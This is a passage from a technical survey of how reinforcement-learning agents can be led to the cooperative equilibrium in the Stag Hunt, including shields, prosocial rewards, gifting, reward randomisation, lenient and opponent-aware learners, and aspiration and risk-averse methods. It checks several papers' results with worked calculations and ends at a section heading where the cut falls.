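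A better argument for the claim is that Stag-Stag is an equilibrium, unlike contributing in that game, so neither agent would gain by removing its own shield while its partner kept hunting stag. This suggests that one shield should be enough. If only one agent is shielded, its probability of hunting stag is always above the 60% threshold, so the other agent's gradient always points towards Stag. Unlike an agent with the pure shield, the unshielded agent would learn to hunt stag from its own rewards.

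A single shield might also have a more lasting effect than two. Suppose the shielded agent's own network has stayed at 50% Stag while its unshielded partner has learned to hunt stag 95% of the time. If the designer removes the shield, the two probabilities add up to 1.45, which is above the boundary of 1.2 between the basins, so exact gradients take the pair to Stag. If both agents had been shielded and both networks had stayed at 50%, the sum would be 1.0 and the pair would go to Hare. Chatterji and Acar's results for the matrix game don't include a pair with one shield or a test with the shields removed.

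In a five-player version of the public goods game, only some of the agents were shielded. Overall cooperation rose with the number of shielded agents, and rose most when all five used the same policy and critic networks. Part of this increase is automatic, because the total includes the shielded agents. The rest probably has a different cause from the one expected in the Stag Hunt, where an agent has more reason to cooperate if its partners do. When the multiplier in the public goods game is below five, each player earns more by keeping its money whatever the others do, so shielded partners give it no incentive to contribute. An unshielded agent can still learn to contribute if it shares networks with shielded agents, because what they learn also changes its policy.

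A softer shield would leave the agents something to learn. If the rule made Hare safe with probability s, two agents starting at 50% would each play Stag with probability 1/(1 + s). This is above 60% whenever s is less than two thirds, and ordinary learning would then lead both agents to Stag. For softmax policies, apart from the safety term, this shield has the same effect as starting the agents with a higher probability of playing Stag. Once the networks had learned to prefer Stag, the designer could remove the shield and the agents would keep playing Stag.

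Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that their method needs experts who can write the right rule, which is easy in a small game but much harder in a complex, changing environment. In the Stag Hunt, whoever writes the pure shield has already worked out which equilibrium is better.

### A shield for the mixed equilibrium

The mixed equilibrium is harder to reach because learning pushes agents away from it. Chatterji and Acar's mixed shield treats an agent's actions as less safe the further its last 50 choices are from the 60/40 mixture. With this shield, agents earned 2.57 a round in training and 2.63 in evaluation, close to the equilibrium payoff of 2.6. Their average cooperation score was 0.58.

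The agents mixed Stag and Hare. Their average cooperation score was about 0.6, and the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.08. Three pairs always playing Stag and two always playing Hare would give about the same average, but a standard deviation near 0.5. The reward varied much more than the cooperation score, with a standard deviation of 0.48 in training. Chatterji and Acar attribute this to the pull of the pure equilibria, but chance alone would produce almost the same figure. If both agents play Stag 60% of the time, independently in each round, one agent's average reward over a 25-round episode has a standard deviation of about 0.46.

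The published program has a more serious problem, because it can't produce this result. It assigns each action a probability of being unsafe, equal to the gap between the action's share of the last 50 rounds and its target share. With only two actions, these gaps are always equal. An agent that has played Stag 90% of the time is 30 percentage points above the target for Stag and 30 points below the target for Hare. Both actions are then safe with probability 0.7, which cancels out:

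π⁺(Stag) = 0.7x / [0.7x + 0.7(1 − x)] = x.

The shield therefore leaves the policy unchanged, and the agents should have gone to Hare as the unshielded ones did. They didn't, so the program that Chatterji and Acar ran probably differed from the one they printed. A one-sided rule that makes an action unsafe only when the agent has played it too often would work. If the agent had played Stag 90% of the time, this rule would make only Stag unsafe and reduce its probability from 90% to about 86%.

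If a corrected program confirms the result, it will be better evidence of what shields can do than the pure shield's perfect score, because the shield tested here would be holding agents at a point that their gradients lead away from. However, it would have to stay on permanently, and it would keep the agents earning 2.6 a round when they could earn 5.

### Rewards that include the partner's payoff

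A designer can leave both actions available and change the reward the agent learns from. Peysakhovich and Lerer call an agent prosocial if its reward includes its partner's payoff. The agent gives weight a to the partner's payoff and 1 − a to its own. At a = 0 it is selfish, at a = 0.5 it counts both payoffs equally, and at a = 1 it ignores its own.

In the running example, this makes no difference when the two players match, because both then earn the same amount. It changes the rewards for a mismatch:

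- hunting stag alone is worth (1 − a)(−1) + 3a = 4a − 1;
- hunting hare while the partner hunts stag is worth 3(1 − a) − a = 3 − 4a.

Putting these values into the formula for the Stag threshold gives

p* = (3 − 4a) / 5.

At a = 0.5, the threshold falls from 60% to 20% because an agent receives a reward of 1 instead of −1 when it hunts stag alone, and 1 instead of 3 when its partner hunts stag alone.

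Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any generalized Stag Hunt, the basin of attraction of Stag-Stag grows as either player becomes more prosocial. They also prove that a single prosocial agent is enough to make Stag-Stag the only outcome that attracts the pair from mixed starting policies, if the weight it puts on its partner's reward exceeds (P − S)/(T − S), which is 0.75 in the running example. Such an agent prefers Stag whatever its partner does, and the partner then learns to hunt stag in its own interest.

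At lower weights, the gradient equations from the theory section give the boundary between the basins for two agents with different thresholds. It is the line where their Stag probabilities add up to the sum of the thresholds. In the running example, this sum is 1.2 minus 0.8 times the combined weights.

| Weights on the partner's payoff | Stag thresholds | Share of evenly spread starts that reach Stag | Outcome if both start at 50% |
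|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 32% | Hare |
| 0.25 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 50% | On the boundary |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 68% | Stag |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 92% | Stag |
| 0.8 and 0 | None and 0.6 | 100% | Stag |

When a fully prosocial agent and a selfish one both start at 50% Stag, with the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier, the first update raises the prosocial agent to 65% and lowers the selfish one to 45%. The selfish agent's partner is now above 60%, so its own probability of Stag starts to rise, and both agents reach 100% Stag at the sixth update. Two selfish agents with the same starting policies reach Hare in five updates.

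With evenly spread starting policies, making one of the two agents fully prosocial also raises that agent's own payoff. After learning, each agent averages 4.04 a round instead of 2.96. This supports Peysakhovich and Lerer's main practical argument, that a designer who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's payoff, may still do better by making it care about its partner's.

### The matrix experiment

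Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this with softmax policy gradient agents in their matrix game, varying the payoff for hunting stag alone. They compared selfish pairs, pairs with one prosocial agent at a = 0.5, and pairs with two. The selfish pairs did poorly when hunting stag alone was risky. Making one agent prosocial led more pairs to hunt stag, though it didn't guarantee that they would. It was almost as effective as making both prosocial.

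In that game, a weight of 0.5 halves the threshold. If hunting stag alone gives a reward of −1, the threshold is two thirds for a selfish agent and one third for a prosocial one. If only one agent is prosocial, the two agents' thresholds add up to 1, so agents that both start out hunting stag about half the time are close to the boundary between settling on Stag and settling on Hare. One prosocial agent is enough for both to settle on Stag if the penalty for hunting stag alone is milder, but both have to be prosocial if it is harsher.

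Evenly spread starting policies give a similar picture:

| Payoff for hunting stag alone | Both selfish | One prosocial | Both prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| −5 | 4% | 26% | 63% |

Each figure is the share of starting pairs from which exact gradients lead to Stag. The finding that one prosocial agent is almost as good as two therefore probably depends on penalties and starting policies like those in the experiment. The theory predicts a large gap between having one prosocial agent and having two when the penalty for hunting alone is large.

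The main objection is that a prosocial agent can do badly with a partner that doesn't adapt. Suppose the partner in the running example hunts stag 30% of the time and never changes. A fully prosocial agent will learn to hunt stag every time, because 30% is above its threshold of 20%. It will then earn an average of 0.8 a round, when it could have earned 2.3 by hunting hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer accept this and say that an agent should play selfishly if its partner is not adaptive enough. They also warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited in games that are not Stag Hunts. If an agent has little influence on other players' payoffs, including those payoffs in its reward adds noise and can slow learning.

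*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* raises another objection to prosocial rewards, which is that they assume a supervisor can force agents to care about one another. This is a fair criticism of training every agent in a group to be prosocial. It is a weaker criticism of changing a single agent, since designers normally choose the reward of the agent they are building.

### Prosocial agents in larger groups

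Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained groups of five agents on networks. Each agent chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four outer agents were connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt stag. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had much less influence.

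The payoffs of the running example show why. Suppose one agent always hunts stag. If it is at the centre of a star, it is every other agent's only partner, so they all learn to hunt stag too, however likely they were to do so at first. In the fully connected network, it is only one of each player's four neighbours. If the other agents each play Stag with probability q, their neighbours play Stag with an average probability of (1 + 3q)/4. This average is above the required 60% only if q is above about 47%, compared with 60% without the committed agent.

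Prosocial rewards failed in a third setting, the weak-link game. Each of five players chooses an effort level e from 0 to 5 and earns A × (the lowest effort in the group) − e. Everyone does best if all five choose 5, but any common effort level is an equilibrium when A is above 1. Even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high, the groups in Peysakhovich and Lerer's 100 runs coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium.

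A player's extra effort in this game is wasted unless everyone else makes it too. Early in training, when the other four players choose at random, the chance that they all choose 5 is (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296. Raising one's own effort from 4 to 5 always reduces the payoff by 1 and adds A only in that case, so it is worthwhile only if A is above 1,296. For an agent that gives equal weight to its own reward and the group's average, A must be above about 780, which is still higher than any reasonable multiplier.

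### Gifts between agents

In the running example, giving both agents a prosocial weight of a has the same effect as transferring 4a points from a player who hunts hare to a partner who hunts stag. At a = 0.5, the transfer is 2 points and each player ends up with 1. If agents could make such transfers themselves, a designer would not need to change their rewards.

Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup proposed gifting in 2020. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, each agent chooses among four actions: hunt, forage, hunt and give a gift, or forage and give a gift. Each gift is a fixed amount of reward. The agents remain selfish, and no one tells them when to give.

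Giving a gift with an action always leaves the giver with a lower payoff than the same action without a gift, because both agents choose at the same time and the gift can't affect what the partner does in that round. Gifts therefore add no new pure equilibria to the one-shot game. The paper treats this as an advantage, because agents that settle on one of the original equilibria will have stopped giving by the end of training.

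In the experiments, the reward for hunting alone is −2, −6 or −10, so the Stag threshold is 75%, 88% or 92%. In both a numerical analysis of the learning dynamics and experiments with deep Q-learning agents, gifts led to joint hunting more often in high-risk games. According to the paper, agents give each other gifts early in training, which reduces the risk of hunting until they have learned to hunt together.

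That explanation is incomplete, because the gifts don't change the Stag threshold. Suppose the partner in the running example gives a gift of 2. An agent that hunts stag alone then gets 1 instead of −1, which makes hunting stag look less dangerous. But the agent would have received the same gift if it had hunted hare, and earned 4 instead of 2, so hare is still better by 3 points. The gift would lower the threshold only if it depended on the receiver's action, like the transfer that a prosocial reward imitates.

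Gifts must therefore work through the learning process. One possible route involves the way agents learn to stop giving. Take an agent in the running example that hunts stag half the time but gives mostly when it hunts hare:

| | No gift | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 40% | 10% |
| **Hare** | 10% | 40% |

With a partner that plays Stag half the time, Hare earns half a point more than Stag on average, so an ordinary agent would move towards Hare. But if the gift is 2 points, this agent gains more by giving less often. It gives mostly when it hunts hare, so as it gives less, it also hunts hare less, and its overall probability of playing Stag rises at first.

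An agent that gave mostly when it hunted stag would move towards Hare even faster. If gifts are equally likely to accompany either action at the start, they push agents towards Hare as often as towards Stag. But in a risky game nearly every pair would have gone to Hare without gifts, so the extra pushes towards Hare change little, while those towards Stag can carry a pair across the threshold. This would explain why gifts help most when the risk is high.

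Deep Q-learning agents may benefit in another way, because they update their estimate for an action only when they learn from rounds in which they took it. While a partner in the running example acts at random and gives 2 points half the time, the agent estimates that Stag is worth 3 points and Hare 3.5. Suppose the agent then plays mostly Hare while the partner stops giving. Its estimate for Hare falls towards 2, but its estimate for Stag stays near 3 because it has rarely tried Stag since, so it will try Stag again. If its partner does so at about the same time, both will learn how many points they get from hunting together.

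Under either account, gifts would act as a disturbance that gives the pair more chances to cross the threshold, so they would offer less control than a prosocial reward. A useful comparison would replace the gifts with random bonuses that take no reward from either agent. If the bonuses produced just as much cooperation, the effect would not depend on agents giving to each other.

### Training on randomly altered payoffs

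Prosocial rewards are one way of altering a payoff table, and they work because the agents find Stag more easily in the altered game. Tang and colleagues generalise this idea. In their method, reward randomisation, the designer doesn't need to know which alteration will help:

1. Draw several payoff tables at random and train a separate pair of agents on each.
2. Let every trained pair play the original game, and keep the pair that earns the most.
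3. If necessary, continue training this pair on the original payoffs.

Training the pair further under the original payoffs tests whether their policies are stable there too. With PPO, the critic has learned to predict returns in the altered game, so its predictions could be wrong for the original game and disrupt a good policy. Tang and colleagues therefore retrain the critic alone first, with the policy held fixed.

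Their Theorem 2 concerns random tables whose four payoffs are drawn evenly from −1 to 1, with evenly spread starting policies. It puts the probability that at least one of N pairs learns joint Stag at 1 − 0.6ᴺ or more. The exact figure for gradient learners is slightly lower. A random table is equally likely to belong to each of four types:

- Stag is better whatever the partner does, so the pair always learns joint Stag.
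- Hare is better whatever the partner does, so the pair never does.
- Each action is the better reply to itself, as in the Stag Hunt. Random tables favour neither action on average, so half of these pairs reach Stag.
- Each action is the better reply to the other, as in Chicken, so the pair settles on a mismatch.

The chance of success is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 37.5% per table, and the probability for N tables is 1 − 0.625ᴺ. The published proof assumes that a pair will reach joint Stag if both agents' Stag probabilities rise at first. In games like Chicken, both probabilities can rise at first and the pair can still end in a mismatch. The correction makes little practical difference: with ten tables, the probability of success is 99.1% instead of 99.4%.

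Importantly, the guarantee still doesn't depend on how risky the original game is. The next table compares reward randomisation with restarting ordinary training from new, evenly spread starting policies. It gives the number of training runs each method needs for a 95% chance of finding joint Stag at least once.

| Original game | Ordinary restarts | Randomised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 8 | 7 |
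| Tang and colleagues, lone hunter gets −5 | 72 | 7 |
| Tang and colleagues, lone hunter gets −50 | about 4,000 | 7 |
| Tang and colleagues, lone hunter gets −100 | about 15,600 | 7 |

Reward randomisation has almost no advantage over restarts in the running example, but only because of the assumption about starting policies. If all agents start at 50% instead, exact gradients always lead to Hare, so restarting never helps. Reward randomisation still succeeds with 37.5% of tables, because half of the random games that resemble a Stag Hunt have a threshold below 50%.

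### Results in a ten-round game

Tang and colleagues tried the method on the ten-round game in which their ordinary PPO pair had scored 20 out of a possible 80. The scores below are again consistent with adding up both players' original payoffs over the ten rounds.

| Training payoffs (R, T, S, P) | Score in the original game |
|---|---|
| 4, 3, −50, 1 (original) | 20.00 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 74.76 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 20.00 |
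| 0, 4, 4, 0 | −470.00 |

In the second row, agents get a reward only for hunting stag together, and there is no penalty for hunting alone. The Stag threshold is therefore zero, so both agents can safely learn to hunt stag. In the last row, agents get a reward for mismatching. They learned to mismatch in every round, and in the original game each mismatch gives the pair a total reward of −50 + 3 = −47.

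The best pair fell about 5 points short of the maximum. A single mismatch lowers the pair's score by 55 points, so the shortfall amounts to about one mismatch in every ten episodes, or one round in a hundred. Each agent must therefore have hunted stag about 99.5% of the time. This is just above the original game's threshold of 98%, so further training on the original payoffs should keep the pair at Stag. Tang and colleagues found that this pair needed no further training. But if each agent had still been exploring Hare in 3% of rounds, returning to the original payoffs would have pushed both towards Hare.

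One objection to Tang and colleagues' method is that it relies on a designer to control both agents' rewards during training, pay for all the extra runs, and choose the pair with the highest payoff. In a two-by-two game, the designer could find the best outcome by looking at the payoff table. Tang and colleagues designed the method for larger games, where the reward depends on a few known events but there are too many possible strategies to list. The selected pair also plays the original game with every action available and no added incentive, so its cooperation no longer depends on the designer, unlike that of agents with a pure shield.

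A further use for the rejected pairs is as training partners. Tang and colleagues trained an agent against four of the strategies that reward randomisation had produced, without telling its policy which one it faced. They then tested it against four new opponents in the ten-round game:

| Opponent | Average rounds of Stag out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Always Stag | 9.31 | 0.77 |
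| Copies the agent's previous action, starting with Stag | 7.31 | 3.82 |
| Random | 5.35 | 3.48 |
| Always Hare | 3.60 | 4.33 |

The agent adapted to its partner in that it hunted stag much more often with one that always did so, but it did poorly against the other opponents, although Tang and colleagues describe it as successfully exploiting all four. Against the opponent that always hunted hare, it lost 50 points each time it hunted stag and averaged −174 per episode, when hunting hare throughout would have earned 10. The number of stag hunts per episode had a standard deviation of 4.33, close to the largest possible for its average, so the agent must have hunted hare nearly all the time in some episodes and stag nearly all the time in others.

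## Simulations that change the learning rule

Changing how agents learn from their rewards can help them reach Stag more often, even with the original payoffs and both actions available. Some methods give less weight to early failures, others take account of how the partner learns, and others make dissatisfied agents explore more. These methods succeed under quite different conditions, and one that helps when both agents use it may do badly with another kind of partner.

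### Learners that overlook early failures

Early in training, an agent that hunts stag alone gets −1 mostly because its partner is still choosing at random. An ordinary learner gives that reward full weight, even though it is a poor predictor of what the partner will do later. Optimistic learners give such failures less weight.

Spiros Kapetanakis and Daniel Kudenko proposed frequency-maximum Q-learning in 2002. For each action, the agent keeps its usual estimate, the highest reward the action has ever earned, and the share of attempts that earned it. It then chooses between actions by a score:

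score = estimate + c × highest reward × share of attempts that earned it.

The constant c sets the degree of optimism. If the partner in the running example plays Stag half the time, Stag scores 2 + 2.5c and Hare scores 2.5 + 1.5c, so Stag scores higher when c exceeds 0.5. The method suits games with fixed payoffs, because if rewards are noisy, the highest one may never recur, and the bonus then shrinks towards zero.

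Liviu Panait, Keith Sullivan and Sean Luke introduced lenient learners in 2006. These agents ignore many low rewards for an action at first, and fewer as they gain experience with it. Panait, Karl Tuyls and Luke later analysed a simpler version, in which an agent collects several rewards for an action and learns only from the best of them.

The simpler version has an exact threshold in the Stag Hunt. Suppose the partner plays Stag with probability q and the agent keeps the best of k rewards. With probability (1 − q)ᵏ, the partner played Hare all k times, and the best reward is −1 for Stag or 2 for Hare. Otherwise it is 5 for Stag or 3 for Hare. Stag therefore looks better when (1 − q)ᵏ is below 0.4, or in general when

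q > 1 − (1 − p*)^(1/k).

| Rewards per update (k) | Stag threshold in the running example |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |

If a pair of agents starts out choosing Stag 50% of the time, keeping only the higher of every two rewards is enough for them to learn to choose Stag consistently. In Tang and colleagues' game, where the payoff for hunting alone is −50, they must keep only the highest of every six.

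A lenient learner deliberately overestimates its rewards, which is a problem if the partner never improves. A learner that keeps the best of five rewards will hunt stag with a partner that plays Stag only 20% of the time. It will earn an average of 0.2 a round, when hunting hare would have earned 2.2. Lenient learners therefore need to become stricter over time, because the optimism that helps while the partner is learning is harmful once the partner has settled on Hare.

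### An agent's effect on its partner's learning

Ordinary learners also ignore their own effect on what the partner learns next, and opponent-aware methods correct this. LOLA, one of the seven methods that Shi and colleagues compared, adds this effect to the gradient. Meta-MAPG, which Dong-Ki Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends the idea to several future updates.

The running example shows how the extra term works. Let x and y again be the two agents' probabilities of playing Stag, and let α be the learning rate. The ordinary gradient for the first agent is 5y − 3. Its partner is about to change y by α(5x − 3), so raising x by a small amount raises the partner's next y by 5α times that amount. The first agent's payoff rises with y at a rate of 1 + 5x. Multiplying these two effects gives the peer-learning term, and the full gradient becomes

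5y − 3 + 5α(1 + 5x).

If both agents start with a 50% chance of playing Stag and α = 0.1, the ordinary gradient is −0.5 and the peer-learning term is 1.75. The sum is positive, so one update raises both agents' chance of playing Stag to 62.5%, which is past the threshold. Each agent is still selfish, unlike a prosocial agent, but it gives up some reward now to make its partner more cooperative.

The term never points towards Hare in a Stag Hunt, because a player never does worse when its partner switches from Hare to Stag. But it can be weak. With softmax policies, its size relative to the ordinary gradient is multiplied by [y(1 − y)]², where y is the partner's probability of playing Stag. This factor is 1/16 when y is 50% and close to zero when the partner almost always plays the same action, so an agent can influence an undecided partner far more easily than a committed one.

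### How much the Stag basin grows

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a 21 × 21 grid of starting policies. Ordinary policy gradient led to Stag from 27.0% of the grid, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. At 72 of the 441 grid points, Meta-MAPG usually reached Stag and ordinary policy gradient usually did not, while the reverse happened at none. The gains were concentrated near the boundary between the basins under ordinary policy gradient, where a small push is enough to change the outcome.

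The paper does not report its Stag Hunt payoffs, but the baseline allows a rough estimate of the threshold p*. For softmax policies with evenly spread starting probabilities, exact gradients produce a Stag basin of 27% when p* is about 0.69 and 30% when it is two thirds. Hare was therefore probably risk-dominant. On the same assumptions, changing the payoffs to lower p* from 0.69 to 0.56 would also enlarge the basin to about 42.6%.

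Meta-MAPG also has an own-learning term, which accounts for how an agent's present policy affects its own later updates. To find out which term mattered, Shcherbinin and colleagues ran four versions of the method from 100 matched random seeds:

| Method | Runs that reached Stag | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 19.3–36.4% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 19.3–36.4% |
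| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32.8–51.8% |
| With both (Meta-MAPG) | 42% | 32.8–51.8% |

The peer-learning term accounts for the whole gain. The intervals overlap slightly, but they don't account for the matched seeds, and chance is unlikely to explain a grid result with many gains and no losses. Larger updates don't explain the gain either. When Shcherbinin and colleagues raised the learning rate of ordinary policy gradient to match the average size of Meta-MAPG's early updates, it reached Stag from only 27.2% of starts, against 43.3% for Meta-MAPG. Strengthening the correction enlarged the Stag basin further, from 29.8% without it to 62.8% at the strongest setting.

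A permanent correction could keep agents away from the equilibria of the original game, because it may not be zero there. The paper therefore uses the correction early in training and then removes it. It proves that the agents converge to the chosen equilibrium if they are already close enough to it when the correction ends and stay close afterwards. In a test with 80 matched seeds and 2,000 updates, 25 of the 80 pairs reached Stag under ordinary policy gradient, 33 with a permanent correction, and 34 with a correction that was later removed.

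This is good evidence that pairs keep hunting stag without the correction, but it is a weak test of whether the correction needs removing, because at Stag-Stag the correction and the ordinary gradient both push towards Stag, and the probability of choosing Stag cannot exceed 100%. Removing the correction should matter more in games where an equilibrium requires players to randomise between actions.

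The benefit was much less clear with neural networks. In Overcooked, a cooking game that requires two agents to work together, the version with only the peer-learning term had the highest average return over 25 runs (4.77, against 3.10 for independent PPO), but a single run that scored 117 contributed 4.68 of that average. The median was zero for every method. When Shcherbinin and colleagues removed the correction at a fixed time, none of the 25 runs learned the task.

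Opponent-aware learning also depends on a correct model of the partner. Suppose an agent in the running example starts at 50% with α = 0.1 and expects its partner to follow the gradient, but the partner plays Stag with a fixed probability of 30%. The ordinary gradient is −1.5, but the agent adds a peer-learning term of 1.75 for an influence on its partner that it doesn't have. The sum is positive, so the agent learns to hunt stag, as a prosocial agent would with the same partner, and earns less than it would from Hare.

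### Learning from disappointment

An agent can also favour Stag without modelling its partner, by comparing each reward with the reward it has come to expect. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, adds this comparison to a simple learning rule. Under the basic rule, the agent raises the probability of the action it has just played by an amount proportional to the reward. With a small probability, it trembles, which means it ignores its policy and picks an action at random.

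The new rule gives each agent an aspiration level, a slowly moving average of its past rewards. A reward at or above this level has its usual effect. If the reward is lower, the agent strengthens the action much less, but always by at least a small minimum amount.

Chasparis tested both rules with payoffs of 5 for joint Stag, 4 for joint Hare, 1 for hunting stag alone and 3 for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag. These payoffs do not follow the ordering used so far, because a hare hunter earns less when the partner hunts stag than when the partner hunts hare. But a player still loses 2 by leaving joint Stag and 3 by leaving joint Hare, as in the running example, so p* is again 0.6 and Hare is risk-dominant.

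Under the basic rule, a pair leaves Stag more easily than Hare. An agent that accidentally plays Hare at Stag-Stag earns 3, while one that accidentally plays Stag at Hare-Hare earns 1, so the accidental Hare is strengthened three times as much. Under the aspiration rule, both rewards fall below the agent's aspiration and have only the minimum effect, so the two equilibria are about equally hard to leave. The outcome then depends on how a mismatched pair gets back to an equilibrium. The hare hunter earns 5 if it switches to Stag, whereas the stag hunter earns only 4 if it switches to Hare, so the switch to Stag is more likely to last.

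Chasparis proves that the basic rule selects Hare-Hare in this game and the aspiration rule selects Stag-Stag. The second result holds for any two-action game of this type with positive payoffs, whichever equilibrium is risk-dominant. It applies to the running example once 2 is added to every payoff, which makes them all positive without changing the equilibria or the threshold.

The guarantee concerns the share of time that agents spend at each equilibrium in the very long run. It requires trembles to be rare, learning steps and the minimum effect to be small, and any noise in the rewards to be small and bounded. Under these conditions, a pair that has settled on Hare can take an extremely long time to leave. At the settings Chasparis used in his simulations, his approximate formula puts the chance that a single tremble moves such a pair away from Hare at less than 1 in 10²⁵⁰.

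In the simulations, agents with aspirations nonetheless played Stag in nearly all rounds once the runs were long enough, while agents under the basic rule rarely did. The contrast was large, though each setting had only ten runs. Part of the explanation may be that many pairs reached Stag early, before settling on anything. Others probably got there when both agents trembled at once. This doesn't affect the proof, because simultaneous trembles become negligible as trembles get rarer.

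With the 4% tremble rate used in the simulations, two settled hare hunters both tremble to Stag about once in 2,500 rounds. The reward of 5 exceeds their aspirations, so each agent's probability of playing Stag jumps from near zero to about 30%. If two settled stag hunters both tremble to Hare, they get 4, which is below their aspirations by then, and each agent's probability of playing Hare rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A joint tremble can therefore move a pair from Hare to Stag, but it has almost no effect on a pair settled on Stag. The simulations support the claim that the rule favors Stag, although the agents probably get there by a faster route than the one in the proof.

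### Testing beliefs about the partner

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, also make dissatisfied agents less stable, but their agents form explicit beliefs about each other. Learning proceeds in long blocks of rounds called epochs:

1. Each agent holds a belief about how often its partner plays each action, and nearly always plays the best reply to that belief.
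2. At the end of an epoch, the agent may run a statistical test of the belief against the partner's observed actions.
3. If the belief fails the test, the agent replaces it with a random one.
4. If the belief passes, the agent may still replace it, with a probability that falls as its expected payoff rises.

The test removes beliefs that don't match the partner's behavior, so only approximate equilibria can last. The final step selects among these equilibria. In the simplest version, an agent whose belief has passed the test still replaces it with a probability of ξ^U, where U is the agent's expected payoff and ξ is a small number between 0 and 1. With ξ = 0.1, an agent in the running example would replace its belief on average once in 100 tested epochs at Hare-Hare and once in 100,000 at Stag-Stag.

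Yang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches zero, agents spend nearly all epochs at the approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player the highest payoff. In their Stag Hunt example, a player gets 4 for joint Stag, 3 for Hare whatever the partner does, and 0 for hunting stag alone, so p* is 0.75. The worst-off player gets 4 at Stag-Stag and 3 at both Hare-Hare and the mixed equilibrium. The theorem therefore implies that agents with a small enough ξ will spend nearly all epochs near Stag-Stag, even though Hare is risk-dominant.

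This conclusion is the opposite of Kandori, Mailath and Rob's because their players are equally likely to experiment at every equilibrium, while Yang and Wu's players experiment more when they earn less. The payoff for hunting stag alone doesn't affect the choice between Stag-Stag and Hare-Hare, since no player receives it at either equilibrium.

Yang and Wu's method requires a great deal of information and time. Its agents must see each other's actions, whereas Chasparis's need only their own rewards. Each epoch must also be long enough for errors in the test to be much rarer than deliberate exploration. In the paper's Stag Hunt with ξ = 0.1, the formula requires more than 7,600 rounds per epoch, or over 300 episodes of 25 rounds, just to detect beliefs whose error exceeds the test's tolerance by 0.1. The partner's policy must stay fixed throughout the epoch.

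The other conditions are even stricter. The theorem guarantees that every lasting state is close to an equilibrium, in the sense that no player could gain more than 0.1 by deviating, only if the agents choose their beliefs from a grid with more than 20 million steps between 0 and 1. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a coarser grid might work in practice. Still, the theorem is much better evidence about which equilibrium such agents would eventually favour than about what they would learn in an ordinary training run.

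### Risk aversion and a disturbed partner

All the methods described so far try to make Stag more likely. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) instead studies agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, so that they depend less on a partner behaving as expected. The agents also choose partly at random, which under suitable settings gives the method a single, stable solution to learn.

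In the Stag Hunt used by Gonzales and colleagues, agents collect resources on a 9 × 9 grid and then meet to receive their payoffs. Joint Stag pays 4 each and joint Hare 2 each, while a mismatch pays 0 to the stag hunter and 2 to the hare hunter. Gonzales and colleagues call Hare risk-dominant, but with these payoffs Stag and Hare have equal expected value when the partner plays Stag with probability p* = 0.5, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

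In a tied game, any risk aversion is enough to favour Hare. The paper's standard measure of risk replaces an average payoff with

−(1/a) × log(average of e^(−a × payoff)),

where a larger a means greater aversion. For a single choice between the two actions, this changes the Stag threshold to 1/(1 + e^(−2a)). The threshold is 50% without risk aversion, 73% at a = 0.5 and 88% at a = 1. Waldner and colleagues' simulated people had a higher threshold for a similar reason.

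The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag, for a combined return of about 60, while the most risk-averse ones hunted hare, for about 20. (In the paper's experiments, a lower value of the risk parameter means more risk aversion, the reverse of its formal definition.) The reward for joint Stag is only twice that for joint Hare, so the threefold difference in returns must also reflect how often the agents met or how often their choices matched. Agents trained with two comparison methods that lack risk aversion also ended up hunting stag.

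Gonzales and colleagues then disturbed the trained pairs. At each step, with some probability, they replaced one agent's chosen action with a fixed one, such as a move in one set direction. They averaged 200 test runs at each level of disturbance and reported the share of the original return that the pair kept. The most risk-averse agents kept most of their return at every level, while the stag hunters' share fell sharply.

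A pair can keep a larger share of its original return than another pair and still earn less. A pair that falls from 60 to 40 loses a third of its return but still earns twice as much as an undisturbed pair at 20. In the running example, if a player's partner switches to the other action in 20% of rounds, a stag hunter's average payoff falls from 5 to 3.8, while a hare hunter's rises from 2 to 2.2. The hare hunter keeps 110% of its original payoff and the stag hunter 76%, but the stag hunter still earns more. It would earn less than the hare hunter only if the partner switched in more than about 43% of rounds.

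The test does show that agents can earn a high return with their training partner without being robust to a different one, as the stag hunters did. The hare hunters were robust mainly because their payoff hardly depends on the partner, so they didn't need to adapt. Neither kind of agent showed that it could hunt stag with a willing partner and switch to hunting hare with an unwilling one.

Gonzales and colleagues tested agents with unfamiliar partners only in Overcooked. When they paired agents trained by different methods, moderately risk-averse agents earned about two to three times as much as partners trained to play Nash equilibria. Comparing partners' earnings would be misleading in their Stag Hunt, because a hare hunter paired with a stag hunter would earn 2 to its partner's 0, even though two stag hunters would earn 4 each.

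## Grid-world versions of the game

In a grid world, an agent has to walk to the stag and arrive when its partner does, whereas in a payoff table it hunts stag by choosing one action. Ordinary learners usually fail to hunt together in both versions. In a grid world, they may avoid the stag because hunting alone is risky, as in a payoff table, or they may never have learned to carry out a joint hunt, which can't happen in a payoff table.

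### What a payoff table leaves out

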